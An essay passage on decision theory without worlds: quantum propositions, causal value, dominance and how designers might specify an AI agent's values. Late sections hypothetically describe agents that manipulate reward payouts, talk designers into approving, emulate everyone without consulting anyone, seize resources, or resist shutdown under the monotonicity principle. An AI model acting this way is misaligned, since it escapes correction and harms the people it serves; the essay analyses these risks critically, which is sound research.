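Classical logic holds among propositions that a single measurement can settle together. These *compatible* propositions form Boolean algebras, and *The Quantum Formalism Revisited* (2025) notes that quantum probability reduces to classical probability on each of them. One such algebra comes from a, b and c, and another from b, d and e. Each has three worlds, since exactly one of the spins along its three axes is zero.

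To settle the propositions in all these algebras at once, a world would have to make exactly one line true in every set of perpendicular lines that fills the space. In 1967, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that this is impossible in three or more dimensions. Their proof used 117 propositions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Kochen-Specker Theorem* gives a much shorter one for four dimensions. It uses 18 lines in nine sets of four perpendicular lines, with each line in exactly two sets. If each set contained exactly one true line, there would be nine true entries in total, but each true line appears twice, so the total must be even.

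A defender of worlds can avoid the theorem's conclusion by letting the answer to a question depend on what else is measured. In the spin example, b might be true when measured with a and c but false when measured with d and e, so b would no longer be one proposition with one value.

Each line in this quantum logic is an atom, so Demski would call it a world. But a line doesn't determine the truth of every proposition, because d is neither true nor false given a. This is the reverse of Bolker's algebra, which has ultrafilters but no atoms.

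Bolker's algebra has no points, but it is still a locale. *No-go theorems for functorial localic spectra of noncommutative rings* (van den Berg and Heunen, 2011) proves that the same approach fails for quantum propositions. The result covers any method that assigns a locale to each collection of propositions, gives Boolean algebras their usual Stone spaces, and turns translations into continuous maps. In three or more dimensions, such a method must give quantum propositions the trivial locale, where the certain and the impossible proposition coincide. This happens because the Boolean algebras of compatible propositions cannot be combined into one without contradiction.

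*The Born rule as structure of spectral bundles* (Fauser, Raynaud and Vickers, 2012) describes approaches that avoid the combination by keeping a separate classical space for each set of compatible measurements and studying how these spaces fit together. These approaches have worlds for each kind of measurement, but none for the system as a whole.

### Desirability as a ratio of traces

An agent can still have probabilities and desirabilities. Let its probabilities be additive for perpendicular subspaces. Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that in three or more dimensions, every such assignment has the form

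P(X) = tr(ρΠ_X),

where ρ is a fixed matrix, Π_X is the matrix that projects vectors onto the subspace X, and tr is the *trace*, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Since v can be negative, Gleason's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Benedetto, Koprowski and Nolan (2020), in *A Generalization of Gleason's Frame Function for Quantum Measurement*, extend the theorem to bounded functions that can be negative, in finitely many dimensions. They subtract the function's lowest value so that nothing is negative, apply Gleason's theorem and then undo the subtraction. If the agent's desirabilities are bounded, so is v, and there is a second matrix κ such that

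V(X) = tr(κΠ_X) / tr(ρΠ_X)

for every X with positive probability. Without a bound, the result can fail, as it could when we recovered utilities on the Stone space.

It also fails in two dimensions, where each line is perpendicular to only one other. We can therefore assign probabilities to each pair separately, and these need not come from a matrix. We can also choose one true line from each pair separately, so worlds exist in two dimensions.

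For the spin-1 particle, suppose a, b and c have the same probabilities and desirabilities as the regions A, B and C in the earlier unit-interval example. The diagonal entries are then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for ρ, and 2, 0 and −2 for κ. Let all other entries be zero, except the two entries of κ that link a and c, which are 0.7.

| Proposition | P | v | Desirability v/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (spin along z is 1) | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
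| b (spin along z is 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| c (spin along z is −1) | 0.5 | −2 | −4 |
| d (spin along y is 0) | 0.35 | 0.7 | 2 |
| e (spin along x is 0) | 0.35 | −0.7 | −2 |
| a or c, also d or e | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Jeffrey's rule gives the last row from a and c, and also from d and e. These numbers don't come from an assignment of utilities to worlds, because there are no worlds. This is a stronger case than the coarse regions of the interval, where a defender of worlds could insist that the points existed all along.

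### Bolker's challenge

The theory began in quantum logic. Bolker first studied the averaging axiom in the hope of proving theorems about subspaces, and admits that he "never came close". He still thought that averaging made sense there, and challenged decision theorists to find a use for it. In *The Logic of Decision*, the slides for a talk in honour of Jeffrey, Bolker (1998) notes that the expected value of an observable (a measurable quantity) "still averages".

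The ratio of traces satisfies averaging, because both v and P add up over perpendicular subspaces. But it need not equal the expected value after a measurement. Suppose the agent has ruled out b, considers d 90 per cent likely and e 10 per cent likely, and values d at 10 and e at −10. Its prospects are worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If it measures the spin along z, it will find a or c. Either result makes d and e equally likely, so its prospects are then worth 0. So "a or c" is worth 8 although finding a and finding c are both worth 0, which violates averaging.

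The measurement has changed the system. Bolker's remark is correct for propositions compatible with the observable, or if the agent considers all lines equally probable. In other cases, the desirability of a proposition *a* can't simply be how good things would be if the agent found that *a* was true.

Gleason's theorem also starts from numbers, whereas Bolker's theorem for Boolean algebras derives them from a ranking. Later work has partly derived quantum probabilities from an agent's attitudes. Lehrer and Shmaya (2005), in *A Subjective Approach to Quantum Probability*, start from an agent's ranking of subspaces by likelihood and find a matching quantum probability in two special cases, one where the agent knows the exact quantum state and one where all lines are equally probable. *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (2017) derives expected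 utility from preferences between quantum lotteries.

Gyntelberg and Hansen also represent events by projections and need no classical state space for the whole set of events, but they keep utility separate from probability, as Savage does. Pivato's *Subjective expected utility on orthomodular lattices* (2025) takes the most general approach, which covers both Boolean algebras and the subspaces of quantum theory. These results make it reasonable to speak of quantum expected utility, but they don't provide the theorem Bolker originally wanted, which would derive desirabilities for all propositions from a ranking that satisfies the averaging axiom.

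### From classical to quantum values

Even a complete quantum decision theory would leave De Blanc's agent with a translation problem. Suppose a classical agent thinks of spin as a small arrow with a definite component along every axis. It might value the arrow having a z component of 1 and an x component of 0 at the same time. In quantum logic, these two propositions are a and e, and their conjunction is impossible.

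The agent can't preserve its old algebra by translating each component separately. Classically, e equals "(e and a) or (e and b) or (e and c)", because the z component must have one of its three values. In quantum logic, all three conjunctions are impossible but e isn't. Any exact translation of a Boolean algebra into quantum propositions can use only compatible propositions, so the agent can keep its propositions about the z axis or those about the x axis, but not both. Gleason's theorem doesn't help decide which it should keep.

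Suppose it keeps those about the z axis. Its old values then determine the desirabilities of a, b and c. Given the probabilities, these desirabilities fix only the diagonal entries of κ. The entry that links a and c is new. If we leave ρ unchanged and require all desirabilities to lie between −20 and 20, the desirability of d could still be anything from about −14 to 14.

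## What is lost without worlds

In both Bolker's atomless algebra and the algebra of quantum propositions, an agent has probabilities and desirabilities but there are no worlds. Besides storing utilities, decision theorists use worlds to separate what an agent wants from what it believes, to work out what an act would cause, and to show that one act is better than another whatever happens. They also use them to construct gambles and to say how good things are once every question has an answer.

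### Keeping values apart from beliefs

Suppose a traveller values a train journey at 8 if the train is on time and at −2 if it is late. If she is 90 per cent sure that it will be on time, the journey has desirability 7. After hearing about a signal failure, she is only 30 per cent sure, and the desirability falls to 1. She now prefers a bus journey with desirability 4 to the train, although her tastes haven't changed. Someone who knew only that the train journey's desirability had fallen from 7 to 1 couldn't tell whether she had lost confidence in the railway or now valued a punctual train at about 1.3 instead of 8.

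In an atomless algebra, examining the proposition's parts doesn't settle the question, because the value of each part, like that of the swim in Broome's example, is also an average that depends on the agent's beliefs. Even a punctual journey might be with or without a seat.

Mennen made a psychological version of this complaint in the discussion of Demski's essay. When he evaluates an action, he thinks about how likely its consequences are and how good they would be, and combines the two. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory seems to leave out these steps. Demski replied that Savage's outcomes must include everything the agent cares about, so evaluating them one by one would be very hard. It is easier for an agent to divide a proposition into a few parts, estimate the value and probability of each, and divide them further if necessary. Mennen answered that we don't need to imagine every outcome to use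 a function on outcomes, just as we can understand a bell curve without imagining every number.

Mennen is right that keeping the two kinds of information separate is useful. The traveller should be able to learn about the signal failure without reconsidering how much she likes punctual trains. The utility density makes this possible because it can stay the same when her probabilities change, provided she doesn't rule anything out.

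This separation depends on which propositions the algebra contains. If it has no propositions about seats, the density for punctual journeys averages over journeys with and without a seat, so it changes if she comes to expect more crowded trains. Worlds recovered from the same propositions have the same limitation.

### Working out what an act would cause

Mennen also suspected that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory builds in *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an act by how good the outcomes are for which it is evidence. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act would bring about. In Broome's example of the twins who think alike, the two theories disagree:

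| Your act | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty | Desirability | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Nasty | 7 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |

The last column assumes you think you and your twin are each equally likely to act nice or nasty. Your act doesn't affect hers, so a causal theorist keeps the probability of each of your twin's acts at 0.5 whichever act you consider.

In 1976, the philosopher David Lewis introduced *imaging*, a way to calculate such values. To suppose that you act nasty, we move the probability of each world to the closest world in which you do. If you and your twin both act nice in a world, the closest world in which you act nasty is one in which your twin still acts nice. Conditioning instead discards the worlds in which you act nice and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

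In *Imaging all the People*, Leitgeb suggests using conditioning when you learn about an unchanged world and imaging when you learn that the world has changed. For example, suppose a basket almost certainly contains either an apple or a banana, with equal probability. If you learn that there is no banana in it, you should expect an apple. If you learn that someone has just removed any banana that was there, the basket is as likely to be empty as to contain an apple.

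Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025) point out in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* that conditioning needs only an algebra and a positive probability, while imaging also needs a relation of closeness between atoms. But we can also describe imaging without mentioning closeness. Leitgeb reports a theorem of Peter Gärdenfors about finitely many worlds, for a kind of imaging that can divide a world's probability among several others. By this theorem, a rule for revising probabilities is a form of imaging exactly when averaging two people's probabilities and then revising gives the same result as revising each and then averaging.

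This condition is stated only in terms of propositions and probabilities. Conditioning violates it. Suppose one person gives E probability 0.1 and is certain of A given E, while another gives E probability 0.9 and rules out A given E. Their average probability for A is 0.5 if they condition on E and then average, but 0.1 if they average and then condition.

We can also represent the supposition by an operation that turns each proposition B into the proposition "if I acted nasty, B would be true". *Preconditionals* (2024) describes the standard treatment of such conditionals this way, with a separate operation for each supposition. Flaminio and colleagues prove that the probabilities of the resulting propositions match those given by imaging only if every atom has a single closest atom. Suppose three atoms have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second and third are equally close to the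 first. On the supposition that the first is false, imaging could give each of the others probability 0.5. But "if the first were false, the second would be true" holds only at the second atom, so its probability is 0.3.

When there is a single closest atom, the operation preserves "and", "or" and "not", so it is an exact translation of the algebra into itself. Such translations also exist in algebras without atoms. Suppose your propositions concern only your act and a number x between 0 and 1 that measures your twin's generosity, and you ignore differences of length zero. "If I acted nasty, B would be true" is then the proposition that x lies in the region where B is true when you act nasty. This translation requires no worlds, but your probabilities and desirabilities don't determine that it is the right one. We have to assume separately that your act leaves x unchanged.

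*Dependency hypotheses*, which specify how outcomes depend on your acts, are another way to add causal information. Lewis calculates the causal value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

In the twins case, your twin's act can take the place of K, which again gives 2.5 and 4. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis also allowed other divisions into states, provided that each act and state together describe the outcome fully enough that adding K doesn't change its value.

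### Why a causal theorist might still use Jeffrey's rule

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, rejects Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts but thinks causal theorists need Jeffrey's account of value. His main reason is *partition invariance*. With Jeffrey's equation, an agent can divide the possibilities in any convenient way and always get the same desirability. Savage's equation is reliable only if the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, which they rarely do in the problems people face.

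The usual formulations of causal decision theory also lack this property. Joyce supplies it by applying Jeffrey's rule to the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it performs the act. The result is evidential decision theory if supposing means conditioning, and causal decision theory if it means imaging. He concludes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective".

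Joyce's equations sum over atoms, which Bolker's algebra doesn't have. But Joyce's conditions on supposition mention only propositions. Supposing C must produce a probability function, make C certain, and give every X at least the probability that "C and X" had before. We can therefore replace his sum with an average calculated from the probability, supposing C, that utility exceeds each number r.

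But Bolker's theorem does not derive causal values from preferences. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, shows this with Newcomb's problem. You can take just an opaque box, or take it along with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal theorists recommend taking both boxes because your choice can't change the forecast.

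Armendt adds a small, unrelated chance that you will receive $1,000 tomorrow. Given a forecast of one box, you then get $1,001,000 either if you take both boxes without the windfall (X) or if you take one box with it (Y). Impartiality requires X and Y to pass or fail the test of equal probability whichever third proposition we use:

- If the third proposition is that the predictor forecast two boxes, a causal theorist is indifferent between "X or the third" and "Y or the third". Armendt takes this for granted, but it follows if she weights the two forecasts by their current probabilities, however improbable X and Y are.
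- If the third proposition is that the predictor forecast one box, you take only that box, and there is no windfall, the probabilities of X and Y do matter. Suppose that, given this forecast, you have a 10 per cent chance of taking both boxes and a 1 per cent chance of the windfall. Then "X or the third" is worth $1,000,100 and "Y or the third" only $1,000,010.

Causal preferences therefore violate impartiality. Armendt thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory is correct when the dependency hypothesis is fixed, but had not found a way to extend it to causal preferences in general.

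### Closeness from preferences

*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) does derive causal assumptions from preferences, with a different theory. Its agent ranks actions such as "make the minimum wage $15", which don't specify what else will happen, for example whether businesses will close. The theory represents the agent as if it resolved this ambiguity with a *selection function*, which picks the closest state in which the minimum wage is $15.

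Let W describe the current situation completely, and let X and Y describe two other situations. If, given W, the agent is indifferent between bringing about "X or Y" and bringing about X, then X counts as at least as close to W as Y does. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, there are states, probabilities, utilities and a selection function that represent those preferences as expected utility. Two agents with the same probabilities and utilities can still choose differently because their selection functions differ.

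When X and Y are equally good, the method can't detect which is closer, because the agent is indifferent between them. The theorist then breaks the tie arbitrarily. The axioms also exclude some reasonable agents. Suppose that, given a full description of the current situation, an agent thinks raising the minimum wage is equally likely to lead to X, worth 10, or Y, worth −10. It values the action at 0, but one axiom requires it to value the action the same as X or the same as Y.

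*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the theorem to plans with several steps, such as walking to a café and then calling a friend if it is open. Both theorems assume a finite number of basic propositions, so the atoms that serve as complete descriptions always exist. The selection function therefore still relies on worlds, although they don't have to be specified in advance. For infinitely many basic propositions, Bjorndahl and Halpern suggest using "sufficiently detailed" descriptions instead, but leave this for future work.

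### Better whatever happens

An act *dominates* another if it is better in every world. *Causal decision theory* (Joyce 2016) gives the standard example of two prisoners who can each betray the other. You spend less time in jail if you betray the other prisoner, whatever she does, and your choice doesn't affect hers, so you should betray her. This argument needs only two propositions about the other prisoner.

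Without worlds, we can't define dominance by requiring an act to be better given every possible proposition about the circumstances. In the twin example, acting nasty is better given either act by your twin, so it should count as dominant, but given the trivial proposition it is worth 1.6 and acting nice is worth 4.5. If the algebra had atoms, we could apply the test only to them, but in an atomless algebra every possible proposition can be divided further.

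The test can also indicate dominance where there is none. Suppose that x, your twin's generosity, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that you will act nice with probability x. You receive x whatever you do, but acting nice is evidence that x is high. Given that x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, acting nice has desirability 0.507 and acting nasty 0.493. Acting nice has the higher desirability on every possible part of the interval from 0 to 1, however small.

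We can avoid both problems by adding a threshold. Act A dominates act B if, for every possible proposition about the circumstances, there is a possible part T of it and a number r such that A is worth more than r and B less than r given any possible part of T. Under this definition, acting nasty dominates if you receive an extra 0.1 for it, as it should. For instance, when x is between 0.5 and 0.55, acting nasty is worth at least 0.6 and acting nice at most 0.55, so r can be 0.58. Neither act dominates without the extra 0.1.

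The usual argument for choosing a dominant act then works in causal decision theory. We can divide the circumstances into parts like T whose probabilities your act doesn't change, so an act that is better on each part is better overall. In the example with the extra 0.1, acting nasty has causal value 0.6 and acting nice 0.5. The argument fails for desirability because your act is evidence about x. Acting nice has desirability 0.67 and acting nasty only 0.43.

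If there are infinitely many parts, the argument also needs countable additivity. Without it, an agent could, like the earlier one, value a first press on each particular day at 10 but a press on some day or other at 4. That agent would prefer a first press on any particular day to a sure 6, but would prefer the sure 6 to a press on some day or other. Bolker's continuity axiom rules out such cases.

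One kind of dominance argument disappears without worlds. Suppose two lottery tickets are identical except that one pays an extra prize if a random number is exactly 0.5. The ticket with the extra prize is better in one world and worse in none, and many would consider that a reason to choose it. In Bolker's algebra, "exactly 0.5" is the impossible proposition, so the tickets are equivalent.

### Choosing between gambles

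Without the arbitrary gambles that Savage's agent ranks, the Jeffrey–Bolker agent's preferences usually don't determine its probabilities.

The ranking of propositions doesn't determine the utilities either. The earlier regions A, B and C had probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and utilities 10, 0 and −4. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25 with utilities 10, 5 and −4 give exactly the same ranking. B's utility could be any number strictly between −4 and 10. But if some regions had a fourth utility, fixing three of the four would determine the last.

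We could tell whether B is worth 0 or 5 by offering the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The agent would be indifferent at p = 2/7 if B is worth 0, and at p = 9/14 if B is worth 5. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent can compare B with "A or C", or with disjunctions of parts of A and C, but we don't know in advance how probable it considers each part.

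Joyce doesn't think this is a reason to prefer Savage. To measure the probabilities of any two events X and Y, theories like Savage's need a pair of prospects. The first prospect's outcome if X happens must be exactly as good as the second's if Y happens, and its outcome if X doesn't happen must be exactly as good as the second's if Y doesn't. If X is wonderful and Y is terrible, there may be no plausible prospects of this kind.

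Joyce would instead ask the agent directly which propositions it considers more likely, since such a ranking can fix the numbers that its preferences leave open. In the example, learning that the agent gives A probability 0.45 is enough to select the second set of numbers. Joyce argues that there is no reason to expect preferences to reveal all of someone's beliefs, because a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely.

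Mennen raised another objection to limiting the agent to its current probabilities. People sometimes revise their probabilities just by thinking, without learning that any proposition is true, and conditioning doesn't describe this. Asking about likelihoods shows what the agent believes at each stage, but not how it should revise those beliefs.

### Reaching a final verdict

A utility function on worlds gives the value of how things are once every question is answered. If every proposition can be refined, the agent never reaches that point. Its valuation may still converge as it learns the answers to more questions, because its successive values form the martingale described earlier, in which each value equals the expectation of the next.

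To see why such a sequence settles, suppose all desirabilities lie between −20 and 20. Imagine a trader who buys the agent's prospects at their current value whenever it is 0 or less, and sells once it reaches 10. Each completed trade earns at least 10, and a final unfinished trade loses at most 20. But the trader always buys and sells at a fair price, so the expected profit is zero. The expected number of completed trades is therefore at most 2, however many questions the agent answers. The same argument applies to any pair of levels, so with probability 1 the value eventually stops moving back and forth between them.

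If desirabilities are unbounded, the values may settle on the wrong number. Suppose a prospect is worth 1, and each toss of a fair coin either doubles its value or reduces it to zero permanently. Its value ends up at zero with probability 1, although it is worth 1 before the first toss. Bolker's continuity axiom excludes this case, because the probability of a long run of heads approaches zero while its v remains 1. Under Bolker's axioms, the values settle with probability 1 even if desirabilities are unbounded, and the average of the final values equals the original desirability.

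The agent may never know that its valuation has settled. The value could stay at 0 for a thousand questions and then jump to 10 or −10 on the next. The final value also depends on which questions the agent asks. If the agent cares about something but never asks about it, the final value is still an average over the ways that thing could turn out.

It also matters who chooses the questions. Suppose a number x is worth 10 if it is below 0.5 and −10 if it is above, all values of x are equally likely, and x is 0.3. Someone who knows x tells the agent that it lies either in an interval of length 0.1 around 0.3 or in one of length 0.01 around 0.8. If the agent conditions on this, it values its prospects at 8.2. The informant then narrows the interval around 0.3 to length 0.001, and the value falls to −8.2. Narrowing the interval around 0.8 to length 0.0001 brings the value back to 8.2. The informant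 can continue this way, giving descriptions that are all true and increasingly specific, and the value never settles. The convergence theorem applies only if the choice of each question depends on nothing but the earlier answers.

An agent that changes its mind by reflection can also expect its valuation to settle if its values are bounded and it always expects its later value to equal its current one, as London and Mohseni's reflection principle requires. But this expectation rests only on the agent's own probabilities. The agent might trust its future judgement too much and settle on a value that better reflection would have changed.

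## Specifying an agent's values by propositions

The agents discussed so far already had probabilities and desirabilities. Someone who builds an agent has to supply them, and can write down only finitely many. To specify values by propositions, a designer needs five things:

1. *A language.* This determines which propositions the agent can form and what counts as evidence for them.
2. *Some values.* The designer gives desirabilities for a finite list of propositions.
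3. *A prior.* Jeffrey's rule weights values by probability, so the agent needs initial probabilities before it can combine the values on the list.
4. *A rule for updating.* Values have to change when the agent observes something, thinks something through or receives a correction.
5. *A rule for translating.* When the agent adopts a new ontology, it has to carry its old values over.

The Jeffrey–Bolker theory requires the agent's values and prior to obey Jeffrey's rule. It also gives part of the rule for updating. If the agent learns that E is true, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". For example, if "people are healthy" is worth 10 but "people are healthy and at war" is worth 2, then "people are healthy" drops to 2 once the agent learns that people are at war.

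This rule partly answers Kosoy's criticism, in the review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, that the theory offers only "some hint of a solution" because it leaves open which language to use and how to update. But the rule works only if the agent already has a proposition for what it learns. It doesn't cover a designer's correction, such as "animals matter too", or a conclusion the agent reaches just by thinking. The theory also gives no guidance on choosing the language.

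### A market in shares of utility

Demski would handle updating with a market like the one in logical induction. A share of utility pays U dollars, where U is what the utility turns out to be. Traders begin with different amounts of money, which serve as a prior, and conditional bets give the values of propositions.

One kind of conditional bet pays U if A is true and nothing otherwise. Its fair price is P(A) · V(A), the quantity v from Bolker's theorem. If "people are healthy" has probability 0.8 and value 10, the bet on it costs 8. If the negation has value −10, the bet on it costs −2, so a trader receives 2 for accepting it. Together the two bets always pay exactly U, so a share of utility should cost 6. If the market price is 7, a trader can sell a share, buy both bets and keep 1, whatever U turns out to be. The prices violate Jeffrey's rule exactly when a trader can make such a sure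 profit. The agent's values can therefore start out inconsistent and improve as traders who spot the inconsistencies gain money and influence.

A commenter asked how a market could settle a disagreement about value, since there is no fact to show which trader was right. Demski suggested several kinds of feedback. The shares could pay out rewards a little at a time, or designers could enter a judgement about a hypothetical case and leave traders to work out what it implies. If traders disagree about whether the agent should pull a lever, they can bet on utility given that it pulls the lever and given that it doesn't. Only bets on the action the agent takes will pay out, but Demski thinks this may be enough to learn from, and people could also judge the action it didn't take. Even with no feedback, the shares would trade like collector's items, and their prices would become more consistent.

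Consistency is a weak requirement, however. If we reverse the sign of every price in the example, "people are healthy" is worth −10, its negation is worth 10, and a share of utility costs −6. No trader can exploit these prices either. The agent's preference for health over illness therefore has to come from the payouts and the designers' judgements, and an agent that gets its values from payouts may learn to manipulate the payouts, as de Blanc feared would happen with rewards.

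Kosoy also wants guarantees about how well the agent will do, and points out that there may be no best policy when values are discontinuous. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10. Pressing a day later is always slightly better, so no day is best. Demski would settle for a limit on how much the agent loses through its mistakes, measured by people's own judgement of its behaviour. But he says he has not yet tested the hunch that allowing discontinuous values will help to produce guarantees.

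### Two ontologies that may never merge

Demski doubts that any rule could fully handle translation. He imagines someone who thinks partly like a classical economist and partly like a hippie. In the economist's ontology, only individuals matter, each cares only about his or her own pleasure, and market prices determine how to weigh one person's pleasure against another's. In the hippie's ontology, people and things have good or bad energy, and people can be on the same wavelength.

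Giving each ontology a probability of one half wouldn't combine these values, because the person isn't wondering which one is true. Demski thinks something like a conjunction would be closer, since the ontologies mostly describe different things, but still not right. Deciding how pleasure and good energy bear on each other takes philosophical work, and Demski sees no reason to assume that this work ever ends in a utility function over a definite set of objects.

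Kosoy asks why anyone should want to reconcile the two. On this view, a theory of ideal agents doesn't have to explain the preferences of people, who are only partly coherent. People's preferences change over time, and an AI would learn how by observing them, without help from principles of rationality. This division is reasonable, but it leaves the designer's problem unsolved. An agent that has learned how people's values change can predict that an advertising campaign would turn economists into hippies, but it still needs to know whether that would correct their values or corrupt them.

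### Healthy people and emulated people

Suppose designers give "people are healthy" the value 10 and its negation −10, and restrict all values to the range from −20 to 20. The agent then discovers that people's brains might be scanned and run on computers. The new proposition "people live as computer emulations" is compatible with either old one, because an emulation can run well or badly. The agent gives it a probability of 1 per cent, whether or not people are healthy.

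The agent has two plans. Better medicine would give a 90 per cent chance that people are healthy, without emulating anyone. Emulating everyone would raise the chance to 99 per cent, because software is easier to repair. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that nothing else matters once we know whether people are healthy and whether they are emulated. The old values don't say how good emulation is, and there are at least three ways to fill the gap:

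| Completion | Medicine | Emulating everyone | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distinction doesn't matter | 8 | 9.8 | Emulates everyone |
| Assume the worst | 7.9 | −20 | Uses medicine and tries to prevent emulation |
| Ask the designers | 8 | 9.8 or −20 | Waits for an answer if waiting is cheap |

*Indifference* assigns a value of 10 to healthy emulations and −10 to unhealthy ones. Emulating everyone is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 8 for medicine. The agent emulates everyone without consulting anyone, because as far as it can tell there is nothing to find out.

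*Assuming the worst* means judging each plan by the lowest value it gets from any completion that fits the old values, as Piermont and Pivato's cautious negotiator might. Emulation is so improbable that the old values put no useful limit on how bad it could be, so its lowest value is −20. The old values almost completely determine the value of cases without emulation, so medicine is worth at least 7.9.

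This agent is cautious only about emulation. If somebody else had a 10 per cent chance of emulating everyone, it would let the chance that people are healthy fall from 90 to 78 per cent to prevent that. Its caution also depends on its prior. If its prior for emulation had been 50 per cent, the lowest values would be −2 for medicine and −0.2 for emulation, and it would emulate everyone under the same rule.

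*Asking the designers* may change the old values too. They might reply that they had only ordinary bodies in mind, so 10 and −10 apply to the cases without emulation. If they also assign −20 to every case with emulation, the value of "people are healthy" drops from 10 to 9.7.

Suppose the agent thinks they are equally likely to say this or to say that emulated people count like anyone else. Without asking, its best plan is medicine, worth 8. If it asks first, its expected value is 0.5 × 9.8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.9, so it should ask unless the delay would lose more than 0.9. But if it is 99.9 per cent sure that they will approve, asking gains only about 0.03, and even a slight delay could be reason enough to go ahead without asking.

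Whether the agent has a reason to influence the answer depends on how it understands that answer. If the answer is evidence about how good emulation is, the agent gains nothing by influencing it. If the answer itself determines the agent's values, approval leads to 9.8 and refusal to 8, so the agent has a reason to talk the designers into approving. Asking seems the best of the three completions, but it requires the designers to also supply a good prior over people's answers.

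### Utility in everyday terms

Kosoy agrees with Demski that utility shouldn't depend on a microscopic description of the universe, but thinks the agent can still have a utility function. The designers choose an everyday, or *macroscopic*, ontology that includes people and illnesses, and define utility over the histories that ontology can describe. The agent then looks for finer models that explain how the everyday world behaves. It can learn about atoms or quantum fields without changing the inputs to its utility function. The utility function would need a model of a person with many adjustable parameters, and would count whatever fits the model as a person, though the boundary of what fits could be fuzzy.

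Demski wondered whether an agent that started out so uncertain about microscopic physics would fear that any unusual experiment might destroy the world. Kosoy replied that the agent isn't completely uncertain about the details, because its prior consists of more specific models of the everyday world. Demski accepted this but raised a harder case. People may value beautiful things that nobody ever observes, and it is unclear which objects in an ontology such a value is about. Kosoy considered the example ill-defined and asked for a simpler one, such as an agent that maximises the amount of diamond.

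I think this proposal works well for atoms and less well for emulations. If the finer models only add detail beneath the everyday description, the agent is indifferent to that detail, which is what we usually want with atoms. But if an emulated person fits the designers' model of a person, the agent may emulate everyone, and if not, it will regard emulating everyone as the end of humanity. A fuzzy boundary gives a compromise between the two, but the designers still determine the answer when they choose the parameters, perhaps without having thought about emulation.

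### Agents that never abandon their ontology

Arguably, an agent of this kind can't have an ontological crisis at all. If its designers specify its prior and its utility function in the same ontology, every hypothesis it considers is in that ontology, so its utility function always applies. When its observations don't fit, it either becomes more and more confused or, if its prior is expressive enough, finds some way to explain them in the old terms. De Blanc's agent has a crisis only because it explicitly switches to a new model.

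An agent's utility function can remain defined but no longer apply to anything its designers cared about. For example, suppose an agent can think only in terms of classical particles and values healthy people made of them. It could explain quantum experiments by supposing that its observations come from a huge classical computer that simulates quantum physics. In that model, there might be no people made of classical particles, only patterns inside the computer.

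Such an agent wouldn't necessarily become harmless. Suppose it assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to models in which nothing it does affects utility, and 0.1 per cent to a model in which people made of particles exist somewhere outside the computer. The first group of models gives it no reason to prefer one action over another, so its choices depend entirely on the improbable model. It might take over as many resources as possible to search for the people.

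The same argument applies to values on propositions. If an agent's algebra of propositions never changes, its desirabilities never become undefined, but they may stop being about anything that matters.

### Values on computations

Kosoy's more ambitious alternative is a single ontology for values that works with any physics. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) starts from the problem that translating physical states into the terms of an agent's values makes some strange hypotheses too simple. Suppose an agent has a prior that favours simple hypotheses and a ready-made translation from quantum fields to paperclips. It needs few extra words to describe a universe in which a constant of physics doubles whenever all paperclips are red, so it assigns that universe too high a probability.

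Kosoy and Appel instead attach value to the computations that the universe runs. A hypothesis can describe physical states in any terms, but it must also specify how those states relate to the outputs of programs. For example, the universe runs the program that multiplies 7 by 9 if its physical history is compatible only with the output 63, perhaps because a calculator or a person does the multiplication. If the history would be the same whatever the output was, the universe doesn't run the program. An operation called the *bridge transform* derives from the hypothesis which programs the universe runs, and the agent's values depend only on this and on the programs' outputs.

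A single probability distribution isn't enough to represent the agent's beliefs, because the theory would then imply that more or less every program is always running. The agent has to leave some outputs completely open, without giving them probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian* beliefs are therefore sets of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set.

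To build an agent that maximises diamond, designers would pick a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as classical chemistry. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it in that theory. The agent can later adopt a better theory of physics without changing the definition. Kosoy and Appel hope to treat human values the same way, using the theory of people implicit in our brains. They leave open what to do if the chosen theory of physics involves chance.

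Oddly, the method implies that running more computations can never make things worse (the *monotonicity principle*). Suppose the only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent may prefer either room, but it must consider having neither experience at least as bad as having either one, and having both at least as good as having just one. So it can't hate the red room so much that it would rather not exist. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. In Kosoy and Appel's construction for such agents, only the best-off copy counts, so if one copy is comfortable, a thousand others in pain don't make the outcome any worse.

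Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect agents of this kind, or that the formalism may be flawed. They also consider accepting the principle. In a later comment, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

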